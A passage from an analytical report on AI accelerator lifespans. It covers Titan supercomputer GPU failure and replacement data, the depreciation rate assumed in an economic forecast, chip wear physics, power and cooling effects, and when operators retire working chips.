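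The failures also changed how people used the machine. Some users ran smaller jobs to try to avoid bad GPUs. Others requested one or two spare nodes so that a job could restart automatically after a failure. Among jobs on 10,000 nodes or more, the share that used GPUs fell from 58% in 2015 to 42% in 2016, then rose to 78% in 2017. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the unreliable GPUs. Titan therefore lost more useful capacity for large jobs than the capacity of the dead GPUs alone.

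Titan's overall job failure rate did not reflect these hardware problems. It fell from 19% in 2015 to 14% in 2016, the worst year for the hardware, and kept falling afterwards. About 60% of jobs used a single node, so each had little chance of landing on a failing GPU.

### Replacing half the machine

Nvidia had stopped making the K20X by the time Oak Ridge needed thousands of new ones for Titan. This resembled a supply cut-off, but it affected only one model of GPU, and the manufacturer was willing to help. Staff had replaced about 8,500 GPUs by early 2017 and 9,500 by July. Zimmer and colleagues say that these replacements "were either located or manufactured", but don't say how many of each there were.

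Oak Ridge did not have enough replacements for every GPU, so it used a model from Nvidia to choose which ones to remove. The model estimated each GPU's risk of failure from its age, location and past exposure to heat. When failures peaked, the model predicted which GPUs would fail with more than 90% accuracy. The loss of nodes then stabilised.

Min and colleagues report that only a few of the new GPUs installed from 2016 onwards had failed by the time Titan closed. But none of them had run for more than about three and a half years, and the original GPUs had also looked reliable for most of their first three and a half years.

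### What the survival data contain

The public dataset from Ostrouchov and colleagues has one record per GPU, with its time in service, location and any failure. It covers more than 30,000 GPUs and more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. There are more GPUs than Titan had slots because many slots held two or more over the years.

The dataset contains two types of failure. In a double-bit error, two bits in the same memory word are wrong, which the memory's error-correcting code can detect but not repair. In an "off the bus" failure, the node's ordinary processor loses its connection to the GPU. Both were typical signs of the failing resistor. A log that records only symptoms would list thousands of these failures under memory, even though many started elsewhere on the card.

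Min and colleagues analyse only the "old batch", the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016:

| Outcome | GPUs | Share of old batch |
|---|---|---|
| Off the bus | 1,127 | 5.8% |
| Double-bit error | 3,093 | 16.0% |
| Censored (no recorded failure) | 15,099 | 78.2% |

They leave out the later GPUs because those failed in different ways and too rarely to model. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) also leaves them out, to avoid large biases.

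Statisticians call the two types of failure competing risks, because a GPU that fails in one way leaves the record before it can fail in the other. Each type has its own hazard rate, and the overall hazard is the sum of the two. The number of censored units therefore depends on which type of failure an analyst studies. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) studies only off-the-bus failures, so it has to treat the 3,093 GPUs with double-bit errors as censored, and it counts 94% of the old batch as never having failed.

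Off-the-bus failures were most common at an age of about 3.5 years. Double-bit errors peaked near the same age and again later. Min and colleagues suggest that the two peaks may have different causes, and that the earlier one may have the same cause as the off-the-bus failures.

Depending on how the researchers cleaned the data, some of the 4,220 recorded failures may be errors from which the GPU recovered. Double-bit errors can occur in healthy hardware, and Titan's staff removed a GPU only after several of them.

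### How mass replacement hides failures

Some of the 15,099 censored GPUs were still running when Titan closed, but staff had removed many others before they failed. By July 2017, only 9,188 GPUs from the old batch remained in the machine, so staff had removed about 10,100. Since the old batch had only 4,220 recorded failures in Titan's entire life, at least 5,900 of the removed GPUs had no recorded failure.

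The usual way of estimating survival works only if units removed while still working are as likely to fail as those left in service. On Titan they were not, because Oak Ridge removed the GPUs it expected to fail next. Suppose that 20 of 100 GPUs are going to fail this year, and that the operator correctly identifies 18 of them and removes them in January. The record will then show two failures among the remaining 82 GPUs, a rate of 2.4%, compared with 20% if none had been removed.

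Nobody knows how many of the 5,900 would have failed soon. The accuracy figure for Nvidia's model seems to be the share of failed GPUs that had been on its list, so it does not show how many listed GPUs would have lasted for years.

Two extreme assumptions still set limits on the losses. If every GPU that staff removed without a recorded failure would have kept working, the old batch lost at most 22% of its units to failure over Titan's life. If every one of them was about to fail, the old batch had lost 52% by July 2017, after roughly four and a half years. The true figure for that date is below 52%, and a survival curve that treats the removals as ordinary censoring will probably overstate survival from the fourth year onwards.

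In the blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads survival rates off a graph in the study by Ostrouchov and colleagues. In the bottom third of each cabinet, where the air was coolest, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years. At six years, survival was above 90% in the best positions and above 60% in the worst. The three-year figure agrees well with the 97% that the inventories imply for the whole machine. The six-year figures are less reliable because they come after the mass replacement, and Goedecke says he has not looked into exactly how the study accounted for it.

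### Heat, position and work

Titan had 200 cabinets, each with three stacked cages of GPUs. Cold air entered at the bottom and warmed as it rose. GPUs at the top failed sooner and more often than those lower down, and in Nvidia's model, heat was the main contributor to failure.

Goedecke's figures suggest how much position mattered, even within the coolest cage, for GPUs of the same model in the same building under the same management. Survival of 90% over six years corresponds to an average hazard of about 1.8% a year, and survival of 60% to about 8.5%.

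How much work a GPU did also mattered. A summary of the study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory says that "fill-in" scheduling, which fits small jobs into the gaps between large ones, increased the hazard, presumably because the affected GPUs had less time to cool down. In a possibly related finding, Min and colleagues saw a clearer pattern of failures when they arranged the cabinets by network connection than by position on the floor. Titan's scheduler assigned work according to the network, so neighbours on the network were likely to have similar workloads.

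This is compatible with the finding that current alone could trigger the fault. A GPU's resistor could corrode even when the GPU wasn't busy, but hot GPUs appear to have failed sooner. Running the machine more gently might have delayed the failures, though it would not have prevented them.

### Scheduling around old GPUs

After the mass replacement, Titan had 9,500 fairly reliable GPUs and 9,188 old ones, mixed throughout the machine. Small jobs ran well enough. But the laboratory's main purpose was to run what it called leadership jobs, which used at least 20% of the nodes, and a single bad GPU could stop one.

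Zimmer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a job on 4,000 nodes. They assume that the new GPUs together have one failure a day and the old ones five:

| Share of the job's GPUs that are new | Mean time between failures (hours) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.0 |
| Half | 18.5 |
| Three quarters | 27.9 |
| All | 57.0 |

Replacing half of the job's old GPUs adds only 7.5 hours, because the remaining old ones still cause most of the failures. Replacing the other half adds 38.5 hours. It is therefore better to group the good GPUs together.

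The team reordered the list from which the scheduler assigned nodes, because moving thousands of GPUs around the building was impractical and putting old ones in hotter places would have made them fail sooner. Large jobs took nodes from the top of the list and jobs of up to 16 nodes took them from the bottom, so the team put all the nodes with new GPUs at the top. They also proposed sending jobs that did not use GPUs to nodes with old ones.

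In a simulation based on a month of real jobs, the new order gave large jobs about 200,000 more hours per week on reliable GPUs. Redirecting the jobs that needed no GPU added almost 100,000 more. Together, the two changes gave leadership jobs 33% more time on reliable GPUs. Placing a job on more scattered nodes could have slowed communication between those nodes, but seven programs tested on Titan lost little speed.

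Oak Ridge put the new order into use in July 2017. Before that, about 55% of double-bit failures had hit leadership jobs. The share fell below 45% between August and November and was 32% in the first three months of 2018. It rose again in months when users ran many very large jobs, and Zimmer and colleagues say they cannot fully separate the effect of the new order from changes in the workload. They also worked out which jobs the failures of autumn 2017 would have hit under the old order. For October, leadership jobs would have had 69% of the failures instead of 43%.

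This moved the failures to jobs that lost less when interrupted, but it didn't make the GPUs last longer. After a cut-off, an AI company could do much the same by training on its most reliable accelerators and using the others for smaller tasks, such as answering users' questions. But the method depends on having other work for the old chips. As Zimmer and colleagues point out, reordering doesn't help a job that fills the whole machine, as the largest training runs may.

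### Titan in an economic forecast

Titan's record has also found its way into AI forecasting. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of how investment in computing power leads to the automation of work. The model assumes that the stock of computing power depreciates at a rate of 0.3 a year. Epoch AI bases this on Titan, whose GPUs, it says, lasted "around 2.8 years before experiencing failures" on average. It then takes the inverse of 2.8 years as the failure rate. (The inverse of 2.8 is 0.36, so the rate of 0.3 involves some generous rounding.)

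At a constant hazard of 0.3 a year, 41% of GPUs would survive three years (exp(−0.9)) and 17% would survive six. On Titan, about 97% were still in place after three years. Even if all 4,220 recorded failures in the old batch had happened in the first three years, 78% would have survived.

The total number of failures does not fit a rate of 0.3 per GPU per year either. At that rate, 100,000 GPU-years would produce 30,000 failures, close to the number of GPUs Titan ever had. The old batch had 4,220 failures, and the new GPUs added only a few.

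#### Where the 2.8 years may come from

Epoch AI does not explain how its 2.8-year average treats GPUs that never failed. The average cannot be a mean time between failures in the usual sense, which would be about 24 years (100,000 GPU-years divided by 4,220 failures). The average age of the GPUs that failed would be much closer to 2.8 years. So would the average time a GPU spent in the machine, whatever the reason it left, which is 3.3 years (100,000 GPU-years divided by 30,000 GPUs).

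Taking the inverse of either average does not give the failure rate. If five of 100 GPUs fail over six years, at an average age of 2.8 years, the inverse would be a failure rate of 36% a year. The actual rate is five failures in 584 GPU-years, or 0.9% a year. The average age at failure is low because it leaves out the 95 GPUs that were still working after six years.

The replacement GPUs installed in 2017 ran in Titan for at most two years and seven months, because Titan closed in August 2019. Epoch AI also says that these GPUs often lasted more than three years, which is impossible.

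#### A better rate

Dividing 4,220 failures by 100,000 GPU-years gives a failure rate of 4.2% a year, which is slightly too low because the failures are from the old batch, while the operating time appears to include the new GPUs. About 9,500 new GPUs running for roughly two and a half years would account for 24,000 GPU-years. Excluding that time, the rate for the old batch is 5% to 6% a year.

That still leaves out the GPUs that staff removed before they could fail. Counting every old GPU removed by July 2017 as a failure gives an upper limit of about 10,100 losses in four and a half years on a machine with 18,688 slots, or 12% a year.

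| Measure | Period | Yearly rate per 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that stopped jobs | First two years | 0.3 |
| GPUs that left the machine | First three years | 1 |
| Recorded failures, old batch | Whole life | 5 to 6 |
| All old GPUs that left, failed or not | To July 2017 | 12 |
| Nodes lost at the peak | 2016 | 23 |
| Depreciation in GATE | Every year | 30 |

GATE's rate is therefore at least two and a half times too high as an average over Titan's life, and probably more. Epoch AI derives the rate of 0.3 from failures alone. That rate might still be reasonable if it also covered chips that owners retire because better ones are available.

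The long-run average of 5% a year would also be a poor guide to losses after a cut-off. Titan's failure rate was not close to 5% in any year. It was far lower in the first three years and far higher from the start of 2016 to July 2017. In those 18 months, the number of old GPUs in the machine fell from about 18,700 to 9,188. If all of those losses had been failures, the hazard would have been 47% a year. For that period alone, a hazard of 30% a year is within the plausible range. A fleet that lost its supply just before such a surge would at first shrink much faster than one that lost it when its chips were new.

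### Summit and other systems

Oak Ridge's next large machine, Summit, had 27,648 Nvidia V100s and ran from 2018 to 2024. That is about 166,000 GPU-years, more than Titan's total, and companies also used the V100 for AI. A full count of the GPUs replaced in Summit would show whether Titan's fourth year was exceptional.

Goedecke looked for signs that Summit had needed another 27,000 GPUs to replace its original ones and found none. A very short lifespan is therefore unlikely, since Oak Ridge would have had to buy a second set if V100s had typically lasted three years. The lack of such signs is much weaker evidence against moderate failure rates. At 5% a year, Summit would have needed about 1,400 replacements annually, or roughly 8,300 over six years, and purchases on that scale could easily have gone unnoticed by the public.

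Goedecke also cites an anonymous commenter on the website Hacker News, who reported that less than 20% of the GPUs in a university's cluster had failed over six years of use, which would be less than 4% a year. This is weak evidence, because we don't know the size of the cluster or what its owner counted as a failure.

The opposing claim, that AI GPUs last "three years at the most", has weaker support. Goedecke traces it to a social media post that quoted an unnamed Google engineer, apparently from a paid interview with a research service for investors. The engineer offered an opinion about GPUs under constant heavy use but gave no failure counts.

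### Comparing Titan with today's hardware

Titan's hardware was much less dense than that of a modern AI cluster. The Next Platform's *Lessons Learned on the World's Largest GPU Supercomputer* reports that Titan drew 5 to 6 megawatts in daily use. That is about 270 to 320 watts for each of its 18,688 nodes, including the GPU, the ordinary processor, the memory and a share of everything else. A single H100 GPU can draw 700 watts. Each of Titan's K20X GPUs also had only 6 gigabytes of memory, in separate chips on the card, while modern accelerators have many times as much stacked beside the processor.

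The K20Xs were also used less heavily than chips in a training cluster. Only about a fifth of all jobs on Titan used the GPUs, although the share was much higher among the largest jobs. A training run keeps every accelerator busy for weeks or months. But many new clusters use liquid cooling, which avoids the problem of each GPU warming the air for the one above it.

Some of these differences would make modern chips fail more often than Titan's and others less often, so Titan's failure rates cannot be applied directly to an H100 or a Blackwell GPU. There is also no reason to expect modern chips to start failing at three and a half years, because that age depended on one type of resistor, the building Titan was in, and the temperatures inside its cabinets.

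The defect shared by Titan's GPUs is more relevant today. Thousands of them had the same flawed part and began to fail within months of each other, whereas most calculations of how a fleet shrinks assume that chips fail independently, so that high losses in one place are offset by low losses in another. The world's AI fleet is also concentrated in a few designs, such as Nvidia's Hopper generation. A bad resistor would not necessarily affect every Hopper board, because the boards come in several versions and their parts may vary between production batches. But a hidden defect in a widely used component could remove a large part of the world's capacity at about the same time, and nobody could have predicted it from the chips' good record until then.

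Oak Ridge got through its crisis because it could obtain 9,500 more GPUs. Without them, it would have had to keep running with fewer and fewer working GPUs or try to repair the failed cards. Zimmer and colleagues say that the faulty component "could not be easily repaired", but Oak Ridge made that judgement when replacements were still available. The processors on the failed cards were sound, so after a cut-off, repairing the cards could be worth a great deal of effort.

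## Laboratory and engineering evidence on wear

Thousands of Titan's GPUs failed because of a resistor rather than the processor. Processors also wear out, but more slowly, through processes that engineers have studied in laboratories for decades. Current moves metal in the wiring, voltage damages the transistors, and repeated heating and cooling cracks the solder. The physics gives some idea of how chips will fare at ages the failure logs do not cover and how operators could make them last longer.

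### Electromigration

When current flows through a very thin wire, the electrons push metal atoms along. This is called electromigration. Over years, it can open a gap at one end of the wire and pile up metal at the other. The gap raises the wire's resistance and may eventually break the circuit. The piled-up metal may touch a neighbouring wire and cause a short.

Power wires are the most vulnerable to electromigration because their current mostly flows one way. Sapatnekar (2026) explains in *Toward Accurate, Large-scale Electromigration Analysis and Optimization in Integrated Systems* that current in signal wires alternates, which partly undoes the damage. Very short wires can avoid damage altogether because the displaced atoms build up a stress that opposes further movement before a gap can form.

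Engineers usually count a wire as failed once its resistance has risen by 10%. A chip can survive many such failures because current can take other paths through its power grid. Electromigration may therefore slow a chip before stopping it.

Engineers estimate the life of a wire with Black's equation:

MTTF = (A / Jⁿ) × exp(Eₐ / kT)

MTTF is the mean time to failure, A is a constant that depends on the wire's material and shape, and J is the current density, the current per unit of cross-sectional area. The exponent n is between 1 and 2 for copper. T is the temperature in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Eₐ is the activation energy, which determines how strongly the process depends on temperature. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (Babu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a review of how chips age, gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2 eV for copper.

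The temperature term comes from the Arrhenius equation, which describes how heat speeds up chemical reactions and many kinds of decay. For the same part at two temperatures, the constants cancel and leave the acceleration factor, the ratio of the two lifetimes:

AF = exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here T₁ is the lower temperature and T₂ the higher. Suppose that the junction temperature, the temperature of the silicon where the transistors are, falls by 15 degrees, from 85°C (358.15 K) to 70°C (343.15 K). With an activation energy of 0.8 eV,

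AF = exp[(0.8 / 0.0000862) × (1/343.15 − 1/358.15)] = exp(1.13) = 3.1

With an activation energy of 0.8 eV, a wire that would last ten years at 85°C would last 31 years at 70°C with the same current. With 1.2 eV, it would last 55 years. These gains apply only to failures that heat speeds up in this way, so running a chip cooler would not reduce failures from bad connectors or firmware bugs by the same factor.

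The same formula weakens the evidence from Delta, whose GPUs had mean temperatures of 40°C or less. With an activation energy of 0.8 eV, a wire at 40°C lasts about 40 times as long as one at 85°C, so Delta could run for many years without showing an electromigration problem that would appear much earlier in a hot cluster.

### Drift and breakdown in transistors

A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. While it is on, electric charge gets trapped in the gate oxide, the thin insulating layer under the gate. This raises the threshold, so the transistor switches more slowly. The drift is called bias temperature instability, and heat and higher voltage speed it up. Part of it reverses when the voltage is off.

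The drift slows as a chip ages. In the models that Babu and colleagues review, it grows with time to the power of 0.17. At a constant voltage and temperature, ten years of use would therefore cause only about 1.5 times (10^0.17) as much drift as one year. About two thirds of the resulting loss of speed over ten years would occur in the first year.

Switching also damages transistors through hot-carrier injection, in which some electrons gain enough energy to enter the oxide and become trapped there, permanently raising the threshold voltage. The damage depends on the voltage and on how often the transistor switches. The resulting drift grows faster with time than drift from bias temperature instability. It is proportional to time raised to a power of 0.3 to 0.7, so ten years would cause two to five times as much drift as one year.

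Oxide breakdown is more abrupt. A strong electric field slowly creates defects in the oxide until they form a conducting path. At first the transistor leaks current and slows. The leakage then heats the path and creates more defects, until the oxide fails completely.

Many chips can compensate for drift by raising their own voltage. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators*, simulated an AI processor that does this whenever its circuits become too slow for its clock. Over ten years the voltage could rise from 0.90 to 1.02 volts. Switching power grows with the square of the voltage, so the chip would use about 28% more switching power at the same speed.

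The higher voltage also speeds up ageing. In simulations, the threshold voltage of one type of transistor rose by 105 millivolts, compared with 73 millivolts if the supply voltage had stayed at 0.90 volts. Xie and colleagues suggest letting the chip make a few timing errors before it raises the voltage, since language models tolerate some errors. In their test case, which allowed accuracy to fall by up to 0.5%, this reduced ageing by up to 46% and average power over the chip's life by 14%.

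These figures come from a simulated 14-nanometre circuit, an older technology than current accelerators use. They still suggest that, in a fleet without replacements, drift would make old chips need more electricity or a lower clock speed long before most of them failed.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat such calculations for an H100 because chipmakers generally keep the necessary details confidential. Models of breakdown, hot carriers and electromigration require the chip's gate voltage, currents, oxide thickness and wire dimensions (Vora, 2025, *Comparison of Effects of Process Technology-Derived Input Parameters of Die-Level Failure Models*).

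### Solder and packaging

The silicon, its package and the circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, which strains the solder joints between them. After enough cycles of heating and cooling, the joints crack. A cracked joint may work intermittently, for example only when the board is cool, before it fails completely.

The number and size of the temperature swings matter more here than the average temperature. Course material from IEEE (2022), the engineering society, gives the acceleration factor for fatigue as

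AF = (ΔT_test / ΔT_use)ⁿ

where ΔT is the size of the swing and n depends on the material. If n is 2, halving the swing makes a joint last four times as many cycles.

Training puts chips through large, frequent swings in power. When GPUs stop calculating to exchange results, an H100's power drops by 80% almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for training racks. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that these swings repeat at intervals of one second to tens of seconds. One swing every ten seconds would add up to about three million a year.

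How much these swings harm the solder depends on how far its temperature moves in a few seconds, which power measurements alone do not show. If it swings by 5 degrees every ten seconds, the formula implies 86 times as much damage as from one 50-degree swing a day with n = 2, and roughly equal damage with n = 4. If the solder springs back from a 5-degree swing, the small swings might do no lasting damage.

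### High-bandwidth memory

An HBM stack combines most of these weaknesses. Its memory chips are thinned and connected by vertical wires and tiny solder bumps, and the processor beside it keeps it hot. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) compares two large fleets. HBM2, an older generation, averaged 35 errors per device per month in 15,000 accelerators, while ordinary DDR4 server memory averaged 0.07. The 500-fold gap overstates the difference in faults, because one permanent fault can produce errors every time a program uses the affected part, and HBM handles far more traffic.

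HBM3, which the H100s in the Llama 3 run used, appears much more reliable than HBM2. Ko and colleagues put its rate of uncorrectable errors at 90 FIT per device, compared with 5,600 for HBM2, although the two figures come from different kinds of record. HBM3 corrects many errors inside the stack, but some of the circuits that select rows of memory run at a raised voltage, which makes them more likely to wear out. If one fails, it can corrupt 32 bits at once, twice as many as the stack's built-in correction can repair.

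On Summit, uncorrectable double-bit errors were rare but always stopped the job, according to *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (2024). The GPU can often stay in use afterward. Nvidia's GPUs can replace faulty memory rows with spare ones and repair a faulty memory channel, and Linux can retire bad rows on AMD's MI300 accelerators, according to *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025).

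HBM can also become slow without failing. *A Fail-Slow Detection Framework for HBM Devices* (2025) found such cases in data from more than 15,000 accelerators at 19 data centres. One slow stack can delay thousands of healthy accelerators in a training job. An operator would probably remove the chip with the slow stack from training even though it could still do other work.

### How tests of a few months produce lifetimes of many years

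To estimate whether a new chip will last ten years without waiting that long, manufacturers run samples at higher temperatures, voltages or currents than customers would use. They record when the samples fail and use equations such as Black's to convert test hours into years of normal use.

Accendo Reliability's *Black’s Equation* gives an example of a test that raises the current density by 50% and the temperature from 85°C to 115°C. The acceleration factor is 7.87, so 5,566 hours of testing (less than eight months) represent 43,800 hours (five years) of use.

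The number of years the test represents depends heavily on the assumed activation energy. Accendo Reliability's factor corresponds to n = 2 and Eₐ = 0.5 eV. At 0.8 eV, the same test would represent about 11 years, and at 1.2 eV about 29 years.

The activation energy can also change between the test temperature and the normal operating temperature. *Solute-Aware Stochastic Korhonen Model of Electromigration in Wide vs Near-Bamboo Al-Cu Lines* (2026) simulates aluminium wires containing 2% copper. In the simulation, extrapolating from hot tests overestimated the wires' life at 150°C by a factor of more than two. Modern processors mainly use copper wires, so this figure does not apply to them, but estimates of their lifetimes depend on the same kind of extrapolation.

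A lifetime target is different again from a measured lifetime. Suppose a designer wants no more than one wire in a million to fail within ten years. Wire lifetimes roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of that curve is 0.3, the one-in-a-million point lies 4.75 standard deviations below the middle, and the median lifetime must be

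10 × exp(4.75 × 0.3) = 42 years

The designer then uses Black's equation to find the highest current density that allows a 42-year median. A chip that meets this target has passed a test for one failure mechanism under assumed conditions. Its failure rate in a data centre also depends on faulty assembly, memory errors, the boards and the cooling. The target can also be too pessimistic, since a chip designed for ten years may work much longer.

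JEDEC's *Failure Mechanisms and Models for Semiconductor Devices* (2016), an industry reference work, gives equations for estimating failure rates when the only data come from accelerated tests. Field data can differ greatly from test data. *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, a Google study that followed a large fleet of servers for two and a half years, found memory error rates far above those in earlier reports.

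*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of power problems, points out that common monitoring tools sample too slowly to catch the briefest power peaks in AI workloads. If manufacturers design their tests around those readings, chips could pass the tests and then face harsher conditions in use.

### Power, cooling and connections

The equipment around a chip can stop it long before the silicon wears out. Sudden peaks in power strain the voltage regulators on the board, which convert the incoming supply to the low voltage the processor needs. In *PACER*, Jain, Morris and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of AMD's MI300X, which is rated at 750 watts. During AI work, it often exceeded that rating. About 80% of the peaks were less than 20% above the rating, but a few reached 1.7 times the rating.

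These peaks are not necessarily harmful. The industry specification that Jain and colleagues describe allows 1.7 times the rated power for up to 2 milliseconds and twice the rated power for up to 20 microseconds. Regulators that stay within such limits should work as designed, and the GPU slows itself down if the peaks last too long. Without that protection, an overload could destroy a regulator or start a fire.

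The best recent field evidence concerns larger equipment. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts, almost all of whom said the physical stresses on AI facilities were evident. Operators have sometimes had to replace load-smoothing batteries within months or even weeks of installing them. Several people described broken cranks in small gas engines, and one said turbines at xAI's Colossus site had developed cracks. Damaged equipment can also cause electrical arcs that might harm the chips.

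Nobody can calculate a yearly failure rate from these anecdotes, but they do show how much problems with supporting equipment can reduce capacity. A person involved in financing data centres told Malik that some were running only about 80% of the time. If such a site fixed its power problems after a supply cut-off, it would gain 25% more computing time without new chips.

Few failure rates have been published for fans, pumps, coolant leaks, optical transceivers and connectors in AI clusters. The bearings and seals in fans and pumps wear out. When a fan or pump fails, the chips normally slow down or shut off before they overheat, but a coolant leak can short-circuit a board and destroy its chips. The lasers in optical transceivers fade with age, faster when hot, and connectors corrode or work loose.

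Newer racks depend more on liquid cooling and optical links. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Each GPU can draw up to 1,200 watts, too much for air cooling alone, so every rack of 36 needs liquid cooling. Each GPU also has two network cards with optical links to the rest of the cluster. Technicians can replace a pump or a transceiver far more easily than an HBM stack, if they still have spares.

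### Running chips more gently

Operators can make chips run cooler by limiting their power, often with little loss of speed. The last few hundred watts raise clock speeds only slightly, and work limited by memory speed gains almost nothing from a faster processor. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, measured this on H100s and H200s, and *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured it on Blackwell GPUs answering a single request. The GB200 figures are Meta's projections from simulations.

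| Source | GPU and task | Change in power limit | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardestani and colleagues | GB200, training | 1,200 to 1,000 W | 5% lower |
| Ardestani and colleagues | GB200, training | 1,200 to 900 W | 12% lower |
| Ujeniya and colleagues | H100 and H200, matrix multiplication | Each 100 W step from 700 to 500 W | About 10% lower |
| Ujeniya and colleagues | H100, memory-bound test | 700 to 200 W | None |
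| *Where Does the Energy Go?* | Blackwell, one request | 600 to 400 W | None |
| *Where Does the Energy Go?* | Blackwell, one request | 400 to 300 W | 68% lower |

The last row shows that savings can end abruptly, so an operator would have to test each type of chip and task. Meta limited its GB200s to about 1,020 watts to fit more of them into a fixed power supply, not to make them last longer. At that limit, the chips already get part of the benefit.

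The life gained by running a chip at lower power depends on how much cooler it gets. If a GB200 runs at 85°C on 1,200 watts, 45 degrees above its coolant, and that gap shrinks in proportion to the power, the chip would run at 77.5°C on 1,000 watts. With an activation energy of 0.8 eV, its wires would last 1.7 times as long, and the lower voltage and current would extend their life further.

Whether the lower limit is worth a 5% loss of throughput depends on how fast chips fail. If a fleet is losing 3% of its chips a year and the lower limit slows all those losses by a factor of 1.7, the rate falls to about 1.7%. A fleet run at the lower limit would then take four years to match the remaining capacity of one run at the higher limit, and about eight to match its total output. If the higher limit led to losses of 20% a year, the更gently run fleet would match the other's capacity in about seven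 months. Running chips gently is therefore worth the lost throughput only once they start to wear out. But wear accumulates from the first day, so an operator who waits for failures to rise has already lost some of the benefit.

Colder coolant lowers the chip's temperature without reducing its speed, but chilling it takes electricity. Meta's plans allow 2.7 megawatts for computing and 300 kilowatts for cooling on each main switchboard. If colder coolant doubled the electricity used for cooling and the site could get no more, the computers would have 11% less power. Taking all of that from the GPUs would cut their power by about 16%, which would reduce throughput by roughly 5%, based on Meta's GB200 projections. Operators also have to keep the coolant warm enough to stop water condensing on the equipment.

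A steadier load could reduce fatigue in the solder. Meta steadies the load by running dummy calculations whenever the GPUs would otherwise pause, which removes the large power swings and reduces performance by less than 3%. But the dummy work can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and keeps the chip hot when it would have cooled slightly, so it may reduce wear on the solder while increasing wear on the wires and transistors.

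Batteries and rack power supplies like the one in *EasyRider* can absorb swings in power draw without making the GPUs do extra work. They protect the generators and the grid, but each chip's own power still rises and falls.

Capping the clock speed may even improve performance. Jain and colleagues found that frequent power peaks made the MI300X slow down repeatedly to protect itself. Keeping its clock within a narrower range, along with other controls, reduced the peaks and made AI tasks 3% to 12% faster.

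### The claim that heavy use burns chips out in three years

According to Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, GPUs at 60% to 70% utilisation would typically survive one or two years, and an unnamed Google engineer put the limit at three. The stated reason is that heavy load makes GPUs degrade faster than other components.

Load speeds up wear, but high utilisation alone cannot explain such a short life. Running a chip all the time instead of 65% of the time would increase its hours under stress by a factor of only 1.5. To wear out much sooner than its designers intended, it would also have to run hotter, or at a higher voltage or current, than they had assumed.

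Babu and colleagues say that the risk of wear-out in chips rises significantly after 7 to 10 years. For the risk to rise that much after three years, chips would have to wear out 2.3 to 3.3 times as fast. For electromigration with an activation energy of 0.8 eV, a chip designed for 85°C would have to run about 12 to 17 degrees hotter. That could happen in a badly cooled cluster, and a new chip with an unforeseen weakness could also fail early, but these would be cooling or design failures rather than the normal result of heavy use.

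Some heavily used chips have lasted longer than three years. Goedecke cites Google's public statement that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at 100% utilisation. The statement does not include how many other TPUs of that age have failed, so it cannot be used to estimate a typical lifespan.

Steady use might wear out equipment more slowly than intermittent use. A consultant at the Uptime Institute, which advises data centres on reliability, told Malik that AI's changing power demand wears out equipment as over-revving wears out a car engine. The broken batteries and generators support this view for power equipment. In the chips themselves, a constant load reduces wear on the solder but increases it in the wires, where current keeps flowing, and in the transistors, which have less time to recover.

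Training keeps chips hot for months while their power draw swings every few seconds, and conventional tests may not reproduce this combination well. Few accelerators have run this way past their fifth year, partly because many owners have a financial reason to replace them sooner.

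## Evidence on when operators retire working chips

That reason is strongest where power is scarce. Consider a hypothetical data centre with enough power for 1,000 accelerators, each drawing one kilowatt including cooling. An old chip does one unit of work an hour, which sells for $1, and a new chip does three units with the same power. Either chip costs $0.40 an hour to run, including electricity, space and upkeep. The new chip costs $40,000 to buy, or $0.91 an hour over five years of continuous use. The operator has already paid for the old chip, so its purchase price doesn't affect the decision.

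| Per chip per hour | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Running cost | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Purchase cost | None | $0.91 |
| Profit | $0.60 | $1.69 |

Each swap adds $1.09 an hour, so the operator retires 1,000 working chips that were each earning about $5,300 a year. If the site had spare power, the operator would keep the old chips and add the new ones.

A threefold gain in performance per watt is realistic. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the peak performance per watt of five generations of Google's chips. Ironwood, from 2025, performs about six times as many operations per watt as TPU v4, from 2021, but only with 8-bit numbers, which TPU v4 cannot use. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the ratio is about three.

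New chips can also make old ones unprofitable at a site with power to spare, because they lower the price of computing. Suppose anyone could buy as many new chips as they wanted, and each did four times the work of an old one. Competition would push the price of a unit of work towards the new chip's full cost per unit:

(0.40 + 0.91) / 4 = $0.33

The old chip would then cost more to run than it earned.

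A supply cut-off would stop both processes. The operator would keep the old chip, because earning $0.60 an hour from it would be better than earning nothing. As other chips failed, they would free power and space, and the shrinking supply would tend to raise the price of computing. Some retirements would continue for a while if operators had new chips in storage, waiting for power. A war that caused a deep recession could also reduce demand faster than chips failed.

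### The one-to-three-year quotation

A 2024 post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor's account, quotes an unnamed Google engineer, whom it describes as a "GenAI principal architect", on what happens to GPUs after a year or two of constant heavy use: "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". If heavy use did destroy GPUs within three years, few would last long enough for their owners to retire them.

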